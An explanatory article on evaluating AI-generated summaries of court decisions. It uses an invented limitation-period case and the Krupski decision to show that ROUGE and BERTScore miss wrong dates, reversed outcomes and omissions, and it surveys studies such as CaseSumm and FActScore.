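# Evaluating AI-generated summaries of court decisions: dates, events and arguments

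## What a summary of a court decision must get right

A summary of a court decision briefly explains what the court decided and why. It condenses the court's opinion (called a judgment in many countries), which gives the ruling and the reasons for it and is often tens of pages long. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the US Supreme Court official who edits decisions for publication has prepared a summary of each one since the early days of the post. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now also write such summaries in large numbers. Lexum reports in *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections* that CanLII, the free database of the Canadian Legal Information Institute, has more than 950,000 AI-generated summaries of decisions and statutes.

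A summary of a court decision must mainly be right about the dates, the events, and the argument by which the court got from the facts to its ruling. AI-generated summaries usually read well, but someone who has only the summary can't tell whether it is right.

### The parts of an opinion

Most opinions have the same parts, though not always under headings. The facts are what happened between the parties before anyone went to court. The procedural history covers who sued whom, what each lower court ruled, and who appealed. The issue is the legal question the court has to answer, the reasons are the steps it takes to reach an answer, and the conclusion is the answer. The order settles the practical result by affirming or reversing the ruling below, or by sending the case back for more work. A judge who disagrees with the result may add a dissent, and one who accepts the result for other reasons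 may add a concurrence.

The steps in a case are easy to scramble. The press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026) describes six protesters who blocked a private road to a dairy works. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing the public in the exercise of a public right, but the trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer. The prosecution appealed, and the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. The protesters then appealed, and the Supreme Court allowed their appeal. "Appeal allowed" therefore describes two opposite rulings, and a reader who misses a step can come away with the wrong result.

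A summary must report the reasons in that case with the same care. Four of the five justices thought it clear that a "right" in the statute does not include mere permission to use land. Lord Sales found the word ambiguous but reached the same result for different reasons. The Court ordered an acquittal partly because the prosecutors had never asked the trial court to add a different charge, such as aggravated trespass. A summary that omits this makes the ruling look like a general licence to block private roads.

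A summary must report who holds a view as accurately as the view itself. Tan, Grail and Quartey (2024), in *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries*, give the example of a sentence saying that an appeal court disagreed with a lower court's conclusion that certain listings did not target UK consumers. Splitting the sentence in two leaves one half that states the lower court's conclusion as fact, even though the appeal court disagreed with it.

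### An invented case: Harlow and the two Dunmores

In this invented case, a collision injures Harlow, who has two years to sue. Harlow sues within the two years but names the wrong company, Dunmore Holdings instead of Dunmore Freight. By the time Harlow amends the complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) to name Freight, the two years are up.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2019 | A collision injures Harlow |
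| 14 January 2021 | Harlow sues Dunmore Holdings |
| 3 March 2021 | The two-year limit expires |
| 20 April 2021 | Harlow amends the complaint to name Dunmore Freight |
| 9 September 2022 | The trial court dismisses the claim as late |
| 6 June 2024 | The appeal court reverses |

Each row is a date-event pair, meaning a date and the event it belongs to. The issue on appeal is whether the amendment counts as filed on the original date, 14 January 2021. The appeal court holds that it does, because Freight knew of the suit before the limit expired and because naming Holdings was a mistake about identity. It concludes that the amendment was in time.

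Now suppose a summary has Harlow suing on 14 March 2021 instead of 14 January. Then the original suit was itself late, and treating the amendment as filed on the same day rescues nothing. Or suppose the amendment lands on 20 February 2021. In that version it was in time without any special rule, and the dispute makes no sense. A reader who never learns when the limit expired can't see what anyone was arguing about, and a reader who never learns of the reversal takes away the trial court's answer, which no longer stands. (Not every slip does this much damage. If the dismissal moves from 9 to 19 September 2022, the summary is wrong but its legal meaning survives.)

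The legal problem is real, and US federal courts call it "relation back". Justice Sotomayor (2010) wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Krupski v. Costa Crociere S. p. A.*, a case much like Harlow's. Wanda Krupski fractured her femur on a cruise ship on 21 February 2007, and her ticket gave her one year to sue. On 1 February 2008 she sued Costa Cruise Lines, the sales agent, instead of Costa Crociere, which ran the ship. Costa Cruise pointed this out in three court filings, the first on 25 February, four days after the year had run out. Krupski filed her amended complaint on 11 July.

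The lower courts held that she was too late because she knew or should have known which company to sue. The court of appeals added that she had waited 133 days before asking to amend. The Supreme Court reversed. Sotomayor wrote that the test is what the new defendant knew or should have known during the period for serving the complaint, which at that time was ordinarily 120 days from filing. The plaintiff's knowledge matters only for what it shows about the defendant's understanding, and amending quickly is not a requirement.

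Someone could copy every date correctly and report the right winner, but still misreport the law by writing that Krupski won because she had never heard of Costa Crociere or because she acted quickly enough.

### Who reads the summaries

Frank Wagner was the US Supreme Court's Reporter of Decisions, the official who writes its summaries. In *How Not to Write a Syllabus*, Wagner (2022) recalls that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted fuller summaries of her opinions because she believed that busy judges and lawyers often have time to read nothing else. The public also reads summaries, including people who have never read a judgment before. The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026) reports nearly 23 million visits to CanLII in 2025 and lists journalists, students and people representing themselves in court among the users.

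Many readers use a summary only to decide whether to open the decision. Users valued CanLII's AI-generated summaries mainly for this, according to a December 2025 study that Lexum cites. ICLR, an English publisher of law reports, offers AI summaries of around 100 words for the same purpose and tells subscribers not to cite them in court.

Errors may be hardest to catch when lawyers use summaries for screening. A lawyer with a client in Harlow's position, who reads that a court dismissed Harlow's claim as late but reads nothing about the reversal, will skip the one decision that helps, so nobody opens the opinion and finds the mistake.

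### Human-written summaries of single opinions

Researchers usually score a generated summary by comparing it with a reference summary, which is one that a person wrote. Several courts and publishers routinely produce reference summaries, and these differ a good deal in what they include.

The US Supreme Court's summary of a decision is the syllabus, which a lawyer on the Court's staff writes and the justices approve. According to *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of these syllabuses, each must contain the facts, the procedural history, the legal question and the answer. Modern syllabuses give the facts, then the word "Held:", then the rulings. Since 1980 they have averaged 731 words, for opinions averaging 4,151. The syllabus in *Krupski v. Costa Crociere S. p. A.* (2010) also cites the pages of the opinion that support each ruling. According to Wagner, a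 syllabus has to be accurate but need not be comprehensive, since one that reflected every point would be nearly as long as the opinion.

Each syllabus carries a notice that it is not part of the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* traces this notice to a 1906 case. According to Wagner, the federal government had relied on an earlier syllabus in that case, and the Court found that the syllabus had misstated the scope of the decision.

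UK Supreme Court press summaries are two or three pages long, with headings for the background, the judgment and the reasons. Numbers in square brackets refer to paragraphs of the full judgment, so readers can check each reason against the original. The summaries end with a note that only the full judgment is authoritative.

German guiding principles (*Leitsätze*) are much narrower. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the essence of a judgment. In theory the judges extract them from the judgment's text, but in practice they nearly always write new sentences. Of 5,081 civil judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, only 77 had guiding principles made of extracted sentences. The guiding principles average about 235 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), while the reasons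 they condense average roughly 6,800. They have no binding force, but people generally read them more often than the judgments. There are also no binding rules for writing them, which makes it hard to say what a good one is.

A guiding principle for Harlow's case might be that an amendment correcting a mistake about the defendant's identity counts as filed on the original date if the right defendant knew of the suit before the time limit expired. This is a fair statement of the law, but it contains no specific dates, so it can't be used to check whether a generated summary has its dates right.

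CanLII's human-written summaries have become a common research standard, partly because there are so many. *STRONG* (2023) draws on 28,290 opinions, each paired with a summary. For 1,049 of the pairs, annotators labelled sentences by argument role, the part a sentence plays in the court's reasoning: issue, reason or conclusion. According to *Computing and Exploiting Document Structure to Improve Unsupervised Extractive Summarization* (2022), they conjectured that these components would be crucial to a good summary. The counts in *ARC* (2025) support this. Sentences with an argument role make up 7.66% of the text of the opinions and 66.51% of the summaries. *STRONG* also finds that the summary writers tended to put the answer before the explanation, with 54% of summaries following the order issue, conclusion, reason.

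(CanLII now carries both human and AI-generated summaries. It labels the AI ones, so anyone who takes CanLII text as a human standard can check, and should.)

### Summarizing a whole case record

An opinion is a single document whose author has already picked out the events that matter, while a case record contains all the documents of a lawsuit: complaints, motions (requests to the judge), orders, opinions, any settlement, and the docket, which is the court's chronological list of filings. Opposing parties wrote much of the record and contradict each other, so whoever summarizes it has to assemble the story. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) is a benchmark built on such records to test this ability.

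The usual human standard for case summaries comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which publishes summaries of large US civil rights lawsuits. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) collects 9,280 of them. A law student or lawyer goes through the docket, picks out about eight documents that cover the major events, and writes a long summary of around 650 words, then often a short one of 130 words and a single sentence of 25. The source documents for the long summaries average over 75,000 words per case. The writer uses a checklist to remember details such as the filing date, the judge's name, the remedy sought, the date of any settlement and the last action in the case. A more experienced colleague then reviews the draft. A typical summary takes one to four hours, but an unusually complex case can take an experienced attorney ten or more.

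Even careful case summaries contain some inference. In a discrimination suit against Ford, the Clearinghouse's writer wrote that the case "presumably closed in 2008", because the settlement was to last three years and the docket had no later entries. The guess is sensible and openly hedged, but someone checking the summary line by line still has to decide how to treat it.

Unlike opinions, records also grow. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *How we process cases* explains that law students periodically return to each open case. A summary of Harlow's record written in 2023 would correctly end with the dismissal, but the same text would be misleading after 6 June 2024. Part of the appeal of automation is keeping summaries up to date. *Opening Doors with AI* (Whiston, 2025) describes the Clearinghouse's six-month project with the nonprofit Free Law Project to test AI summaries of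 single filings and entire cases.

### Naming and counting the errors

Three kinds of error come up constantly, and Harlow's case supplies an example of each.

- An *omission* is something the summary should contain and does not. Example: the summary ends with the dismissal and has no mention of the reversal.
- A *contradiction* is a statement that the source shows to be false. Example: "Harlow amended the complaint on 20 April 2020."
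- An *unsupported statement* is one for which the source gives no basis. Example: "Harlow broke an arm", when the opinion records only that the collision injured Harlow.

A human wrote perhaps the most consequential unsupported statement in any case summary. In 1886 the Supreme Court's reporter, John Chandler Bancroft Davis, wrote in the syllabus to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The opinion does not address the question, but later decisions have cited the case for that rule. Wagner reports that the Chief Justice had said it aloud before argument began and afterwards left it to Davis whether to mention it, though commentators long thought Davis had made it up. The statement therefore had a basis in what happened in court but not in the opinion, so whether a statement counts as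 unsupported depends on which source the checker compares it with.

*Precision* is the share of the summary's content that matches the standard, and *recall* is the share of the standard's content that the summary contains. Suppose the standard is the six date-event pairs in the table, and a summary has five pairs, with the amendment in the wrong year and the reversal missing. Four of its five pairs match, so precision is 4/5, or 0.80. It has four of the standard's six pairs, so recall is 4/6, or 0.67. The wrong year lowers both precision and recall because the summary includes a false pair and lacks the true one.

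*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.73. It would also be 0.73 if the summary had included the reversal and omitted the collision, although that summary would be far less misleading.

All of this assumes that someone can judge reliably whether two statements match, but people disagree. *Kappa* measures how far two raters agree after allowing for chance agreement. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two lawyers mark the same 100 statements as supported or not, each marks 80 as supported, and they agree on 90. Raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or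 about 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 0.90.

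## Why word-overlap scores miss wrong dates and missing events

Having lawyers read summaries is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a program to compare generated summaries with reference summaries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found that only 20% of studies in the field supported their methods with human evaluation, and only 9% of those used legal experts. More recently, *A Tree-of-Thoughts Inspired Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Judgement Summarization using LLMs* (2026) scored summaries of 50 Indian judgments with ROUGE and three other metrics, all of which need a reference summary.

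These metrics measure how closely a summary resembles a reference summary, without using the court's opinion. A summary with a wrong date can still be very similar to the reference and score high.

### How ROUGE counts words

ROUGE is the standard overlap metric. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) because grading summaries by hand took so long. Even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a US government-sponsored test of summarizers, would need more than 3,000 hours of work.

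ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The formulas are the same for both:

- recall = matching words (or pairs) ÷ all words (or pairs) in the reference
- precision = matching words (or pairs) ÷ all words (or pairs) in the generated summary

A word that appears twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone, which rewards long summaries. Researchers now usually report F1.

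ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

- recall = words in the subsequence ÷ words in the reference
- precision = words in the subsequence ÷ words in the generated summary

ROUGE-L is meant to take some account of word order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5, respectively.

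ROUGE-L takes word order into account only within a sentence. To score a whole summary, Lin's version compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the generated summary. Shuffling the sentences of a case history so that the appeal comes before the lawsuit therefore doesn't change the score.

### A wrong month and a correct paraphrase

A reference summary of Harlow's case contains the sentence "Harlow was injured on 3 March 2019 and sued on 14 January 2021, within the two-year limit." The sentence has 18 words, counting "two-year" as two. Here are the F1 scores for four other versions of it.

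| Version | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "June" instead of "January" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| "filed" instead of "sued" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The two dates trade places | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| "The claim was timely, since the accident happened in March 2019 and Harlow filed in January 2021" | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

In the June version, 17 of the 18 words still match, in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 17/18. The change breaks two of the 17 word pairs ("14 January" and "January 2021"), so ROUGE-2 is 15/17. But the time limit ran out on 3 March 2021, so a suit in June is more than three months late, and the sentence now contradicts itself.

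ROUGE doesn't weight words by importance, so replacing "sued" with "filed" lowers the score exactly as much as getting one word of a date wrong, even though "filed" is harmless. Swapping the dates of the injury and the lawsuit puts Harlow's lawsuit almost two years before the injury, but the ROUGE-1 score is still perfect because ROUGE-1 ignores word order.

The paraphrase has 17 words, of which eight match ("the", "was", "March", "2019", "and", "Harlow", "January" and "2021"). Precision is 8/17 and recall is 8/18, so ROUGE-1 is 0.46. Three word pairs match ("March 2019", "2019 and" and "January 2021"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.18. The longest common subsequence is "was March 2019 and January 2021", which has six words, so ROUGE-L is 0.34. The paraphrase omits the days of the month and the length of the limit, so it should score somewhat lower. But everything in it is true, and it scores about half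 as high as the June version on ROUGE-1 and far lower on ROUGE-2.

Adding more reference summaries can raise the paraphrase's score, since one of them may use similar words. It does little to lower the June version's score, because Lin's procedure keeps the score from whichever reference a summary matches best.

### BERTScore

An obvious fix is to give credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, do this with a language model:

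1. Split both texts into tokens.
2. Run each text through a model such as BERT, which turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "filed" gets a different one in "filed a claim" than in "filed the edge smooth".
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each token in one text and each token in the other. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
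4. For each reference token, keep its highest similarity to any token in the generated summary. The average of these is recall.
5. For each token in the generated summary, keep its highest similarity to any reference token. The average of these is precision. Combine the two into F1.

Recall is the average, over all reference tokens, of the highest cosine similarity between that token's vector and any summary token's vector. Precision is the average, over all summary tokens, of the highest cosine similarity between that token's vector and any reference token's vector.

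This does help with paraphrase. "Accident" can get partial credit for matching "injured", and "filed" for matching "sued". Unfortunately the same leniency applies to dates. "January" and "June" turn up in much the same contexts, so their vectors are probably close. Suppose their similarity is 0.9 and every other token matches perfectly. Then BERTScore for the June version is 17.9/18, or 0.99, which is *higher* than its ROUGE-1 score. (In practice the neighbouring tokens' vectors would shift a little too.)

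BERTScore can optionally give rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If half the references contain "January", its weight is 0.69, while a name found in one of 622 references gets 6.4. Court summaries are full of dates, so this option may well make month names count for less.

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on machine translation and image captions, which are much shorter than case summaries. They also tested it on sentence pairs with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore scored a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 54% for ROUGE-L and 50% for guessing.

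### What happens when researchers plant errors

The June example is one sentence, chosen to make a point. Several experiments have done the same thing to whole summaries.

*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to put a factual error into every sentence of a set of reference summaries by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell. The researchers kept the edits small because rewriting whole sentences would have lowered the overlap for reasons unrelated to truth. Small edits make the scores' weakness easier to show, but a wrong date also changes only a few words.

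BERTScore also did poorly on cruder damage. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) corrupted financial summaries by dropping words, shuffling them, or letting a model fill in blanked-out ones. ROUGE-1 scores were identical for the shuffled and unshuffled text because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. BERTScore rated the intact summary above the corrupted one only 60% of the time.

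Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, found that ROUGE is also a poor guide to errors that models make on their own. Three people checked summaries of 100 newspaper articles for invented content, facts out of context, and wrong or missing names and clauses. The correlations between ROUGE scores and these errors ranged from −0.19 to 0.14. Summaries with invented content tended to score slightly higher, possibly because human writers also add things that aren't in the article, such as placing an event in Massachusetts when the article mentions only Boston.

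### How little an omission costs

ROUGE-1 barely falls when a summary omits a decisive event, because it weights every word equally. Suppose a reference summary of Harlow's case runs to 650 words and includes the sentence "On 6 June 2024 the appeal court reversed." A copy missing only those eight words has a precision of 1, a recall of 642/650 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.99, but anyone who reads it will think Harlow lost. Deleting any other eight-word sentence, such as one about where the trial court sits, gives the same score.

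Real summaries aren't copies of the reference, so consider a 300-word summary with 200 words that match it. Its ROUGE-1 score is 0.42. Adding the eight-word sentence about the reversal raises the score to 0.43, but so would adding any other eight words that match the reference.

Word-overlap scores are especially likely to miss an omitted outcome because outcomes are short. *Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) used UK Supreme Court press summaries as references and found that the final judgment makes up only 5% of their text. A summary that copied everything in a reference except the final judgment would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97.

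BERTScore has the same weakness because it also averages over tokens. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested a wide range of metrics on summaries with content removed, and none of the reference-based metrics reliably distinguished partial summaries from complete ones. Length, however, strongly affected the scores. When the researchers only made the prose longer, which should not change the score, every overlap metric and BERTScore fell steadily.

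### CaseSumm: the top-scoring model made the most errors

The best evidence on court opinions comes from Heddaya and colleagues, whose CaseSumm collection pairs 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions with their official syllabuses. They summarized 622 test cases with three models: Mistral 7B, a small open model; a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,455 opinions and their syllabuses; and GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model. For comparison, they used human-written summaries from Oyez, a free website, and Westlaw, a paid legal research service.

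The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, with the syllabuses as references. The syllabuses themselves average 750 words.

| Source of summary | Average words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 447 | 48.1 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 45.1 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 41.6 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw (156 cases) | 142 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 17.0 | 59.9 |
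| Mistral without fine-tuning | 126 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 54.0 |

Fine-tuned Mistral comes first in every column of scores. Some of that is length. Its ROUGE-1 recall is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's (43.1 against 37.1), but its precision is lower (63.3 against 71.2). Some of it is probably imitation, because the model trained on syllabuses and the references are syllabuses. GPT-4 Turbo, meanwhile, worked from a prompt that asked for a concise summary for an educated general audience. (Oddly, a program had selected that prompt for its ROUGE-2 scores on a handful of cases.)

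Westlaw's low scores also reflect length more than quality. By contrast, Heddaya and colleagues considered using summaries from the legal website Justia and found that they scored 0.97 on ROUGE-1. A check of five summaries showed that they scored so high because they copied large parts of the syllabuses.

The researchers then paid second- and third-year law students to read opinions and rank five summaries of each: the syllabus, the Oyez and Westlaw summaries, and summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and a fine-tuned Mistral model. The students didn't know which summary came from which source. The criteria were whether a summary included the relevant information, left out irrelevant information, was clear, and had the style of a well-trained lawyer. The students also counted false statements. They completed 57 readings of 33 cases.

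The students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo, especially for clarity. Fine-tuned Mistral matched the official syllabuses on all four rankings, but about 20% of its summaries had at least one factual error, with ten errors in total. GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as the syllabuses and Oyez.

Fine-tuned Mistral's errors included the following:

- In a case about law school admissions, the summary described the applicant as Black. The opinion strongly implies that he was white.
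- A summary cited "Sherbert v. Velelline", a case that doesn't exist. The opinion cites *Sherbert v. Verner*.
- A summary had a suspect held incommunicado for five or seven days after signing a statement. According to his testimony, it was until five or seven days after his *arrest*.
- A summary reported that a trial court ruled for a prisoner and found the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional. The trial court had rejected all his arguments.

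The third error is a mismatched date-event pair, in which the interval is right but starts from the wrong event. If a reference had the same sentence but ended with "after his arrest", the false version would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.81. The fourth error is a reversed outcome, such as a statement that Harlow won in the trial court.

GPT-4 Turbo's errors were subtler. According to its summary of a case about misuse of the flag, the Supreme Court rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol. The Court actually assumed for the sake of argument that the interest was valid and ruled against the state anyway, so the summary gave the wrong reason for the correct outcome. An overlap metric is even less likely to detect this error because the false sentence uses all the right vocabulary.

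The study is small, and ten errors are too few to give a precise error rate. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of about half a rank or more. Both models also date from 2023, so their error rates can't be applied to current models. But the weakness of the scores doesn't depend on the model. Anyone who had used the scores in the table above to pick a summarizer would have picked the one that made the most mistakes.

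### Where overlap and readers agree

Overlap scores still carry some information about the quality of a summary. For each opinion, Heddaya and colleagues ranked the summaries by each metric and computed the correlation with the students' rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They did the same for G-Eval, in which a GPT-4 model grades the summary against written instructions and, for most criteria, also reads the opinion. They list the grader as GPT-4o in their tables but as an earlier version of GPT-4 in their appendix. Each result in the G-Eval column below comes from instructions that covered the quality named in that row.

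| Students' ranking for | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including the relevant | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Leaving out the irrelevant | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Clarity | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Legal style | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

ROUGE-L does best on including relevant information, at 0.57. That is a respectable figure for a program that only counts words, and it beats a language model that was given the opinion. This makes sense because a summary that covers the same material as the syllabus will usually share more of its words.

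But ROUGE-L has a correlation of −0.26 with readers' rankings of how well summaries leave out irrelevant material, so readers tended to find higher-scoring summaries more padded. Length could explain much of both results. A longer summary has room for more material, both relevant and irrelevant, and when every candidate is shorter than the reference, extra words mostly raise recall.

G-Eval's rankings correlate better with the students' rankings on clarity, though not strongly, and hardly at all on irrelevant material. When G-Eval was instructed to judge irrelevant material, its rankings had a correlation of 0.06 with the students' rankings for that criterion and 0.51 with their rankings for including relevant information.

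The researchers didn't compute a correlation for the error counts. The closest available evidence is G-Eval's average score for factual consistency, on a scale of 1 to 5. Fine-tuned Mistral got 3.1, the lowest of the five sources, while the Court's syllabuses got 4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo got 4.4. G-Eval therefore ranked the error-prone summaries last, which ROUGE and BERTScore did not. It also ranked GPT-4 Turbo above the Court's syllabuses, but that result is somewhat suspect because G-Eval's grading model belongs to the same family as GPT-4 Turbo.

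### An earlier warning from India

Word-overlap scores already failed to match readers' judgments before chatbots. Shukla and colleagues tested 25 versions of summarization methods on 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments. Three legal experts (two recent law graduates and a senior law professor) then graded 35 summaries, which seven of the methods had produced from five judgments.

The correlation between the experts' overall grades and the automatic scores was 0.212 for ROUGE-1, 0.208 for ROUGE-2, 0.132 for ROUGE-L and 0.067 for BERTScore. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, partly because each is an average of seven correlations, one per method, and a correlation computed from only five summaries is very noisy. The researchers also chose the five judgments on which the methods had the highest ROUGE-L scores, which leaves out the bad summaries that might be easiest to detect with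 a metric. The experts themselves agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.525.

The experts gave their highest overall grade, 3.9 out of 5, to DSDR, which picks sentences out of the judgment. Its ROUGE-L score on the 100 judgments, 0.270, was the lowest of the seven methods. The two lowest overall grades, 2.8 and 2.6, went to fine-tuned versions of BART, a model that writes new sentences. Their ROUGE-L scores were higher, at 0.330 and 0.311.

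The gap was widest on the court's final ruling. DSDR scored 4.2 out of 5 for representing it, and the two BART versions scored 0.9 and 0.8. The BART summaries mostly failed to convey the outcome of the case, and their ROUGE scores did not reflect this failure.

BERTScore barely distinguished any of the methods. Across all 25 versions it ranged only from 0.809 to 0.856, while ROUGE-2 went from 0.053 to 0.255. (Zhang and colleagues knew that raw scores bunch together. They offer a rescaled version, which subtracts the average score b of randomly paired sentences and divides by 1 − b. This spreads the numbers out but leaves the ranking as it was.)

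### What overlap scores are still good for

Overlap scores are fast to compute and give the same result every time. Zhang and colleagues ran BERTScore, the slower kind of overlap score, on 192 sentence pairs a second using one graphics card. The CaseSumm researchers estimated that their law students needed about 45 minutes per case. A developer who changes a summarizer every day can't wait for law students, so a score that correlates with coverage at 0.57 is useful.

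Word-overlap scores are most trustworthy as averages. When Lin tested ROUGE against human judges, he compared each system's average score with its average human grade, often over more than a hundred summaries. He wasn't trying to judge individual summaries, and the arithmetic above shows why ROUGE can't judge them.

Word-overlap scores are useful for comparing versions of the same summarizer on the same cases and at the same length. If recall drops sharply, the summary is probably missing something, and a person should check it. Very low scores also reveal outright failures. One model in the study by Shukla and colleagues had a ROUGE-2 score of 0.053 before fine-tuning and 0.235 after it. Very high scores can reveal copying, as with Justia.

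Comparisons between different summarizers are much riskier, especially if one writes longer summaries or was trained on the reference summaries. Even a high overlap score is not evidence that the dates are right or that the summary includes the outcome. Steffes and colleagues likewise say that ROUGE addresses completeness, but that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore takes correctness into account.

Some recent work on legal summaries therefore measures resemblance to the reference summary separately from consistency with the judgment. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) uses ROUGE and BERTScore only for resemblance, and other metrics for consistency. Consistency metrics need testing too. Shukla and colleagues dropped an automatic consistency checker after it gave low scores, averaging 0.485 and 0.367, to the human-written reference summaries. *Supporting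 Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a broader move towards checking summaries fact by fact, which requires someone to decide which facts to check and what to check them against.

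## Choosing the standard of comparison and the units to check

Evaluators who check a summary fact by fact must first choose whether to compare it with a reference summary, the source (the opinion or case record), or both. They must then decide how to divide the texts into units small enough to compare. Both choices affect the score.

### A reference summary or the source

A reference summary shows what a knowledgeable person thought worth including. But it leaves out most of the opinion, including a lot that another good summary might mention. Suppose the reference summary of Harlow's case has four of the six date-event pairs: the collision, the original suit, the amendment and the reversal. Two generated summaries repeat those four correctly, and each adds a fifth:

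- Summary A adds that the two-year limit expired on 3 March 2021, which is true.
- Summary B adds that the trial court dismissed the claim on 9 September 2020, which is two years too early and before Harlow had even sued.

Both summaries have a recall of 4/4 and a precision of 4/5 when measured against the reference, because each includes a fifth pair that the reference lacks. The reference can't be used to check whether that pair is correct. Summary A contains no errors, and readers need its extra pair to understand the dispute. Measuring against the opinion instead raises Summary A's precision to 5/5 but leaves Summary B's at 4/5, because the opinion doesn't support Summary B's extra pair.

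An evaluator can use the opinion to check almost any statement about the case, but not to determine which facts matter. If the opinion contains 200 facts and a good summary includes 20 of them, the summary's recall against the opinion is 0.10, the same as that of a summary with 20 trivial facts.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype that checks summaries of witness testimony against the transcripts, which average about 3,760 lines. A language model extracts every self-contained key fact from the transcript, with page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0). The system also checks the summary's own citations. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gives the amount without mentioning life insurance. Users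 decide which missing facts are worth adding, and the paper proposes letting them mark some facts as vital. It reports no test of the system's accuracy.

Source-based checking also has a problem specific to law, because opinions report arguments that the court goes on to reject. If the opinion in Harlow's case sets out Freight's argument that it never knew of the suit, a careless checker will take that as support for the statement "Freight did not know of the suit", which is the opposite of what the court held. The problem is worse with case records, because the parties wrote much of them.

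It therefore makes sense to check precision against the source and recall against a reference summary. The reference can still omit something important. Tan and colleagues suggest using several references, as an older method called Pyramid does. Pyramid gives more weight to content that more of the reference writers included. But most opinions have at most one human-written summary.

### Atomic facts

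Lawyers seem to work through a text in pieces. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports asking four lawyers how they review an answer to a legal question and finding that they typically consider whether each correct assertion is relevant. The difficulty is deciding how big each piece should be.

The best-known small unit is the atomic fact, a short statement that can be true or false by itself. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, used it to check biographies that language models had written. They chose it over the sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The method has three steps:

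1. Extraction: a language model splits the text into atomic facts. In the original study, people then corrected the list.
2. Matching: a person, or a model that has retrieved relevant passages, decides whether a trusted source supports each fact. Here the source was Wikipedia.
3. Scoring: the score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts in the text. A system's overall score is the average over all the texts it agreed to write.

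The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Those scores are now out of date, but the method is still influential and is good at catching wrong dates. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. In a third of them, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted a particular word or number. For example, one biography gave November 2023 instead of November 2020 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen.

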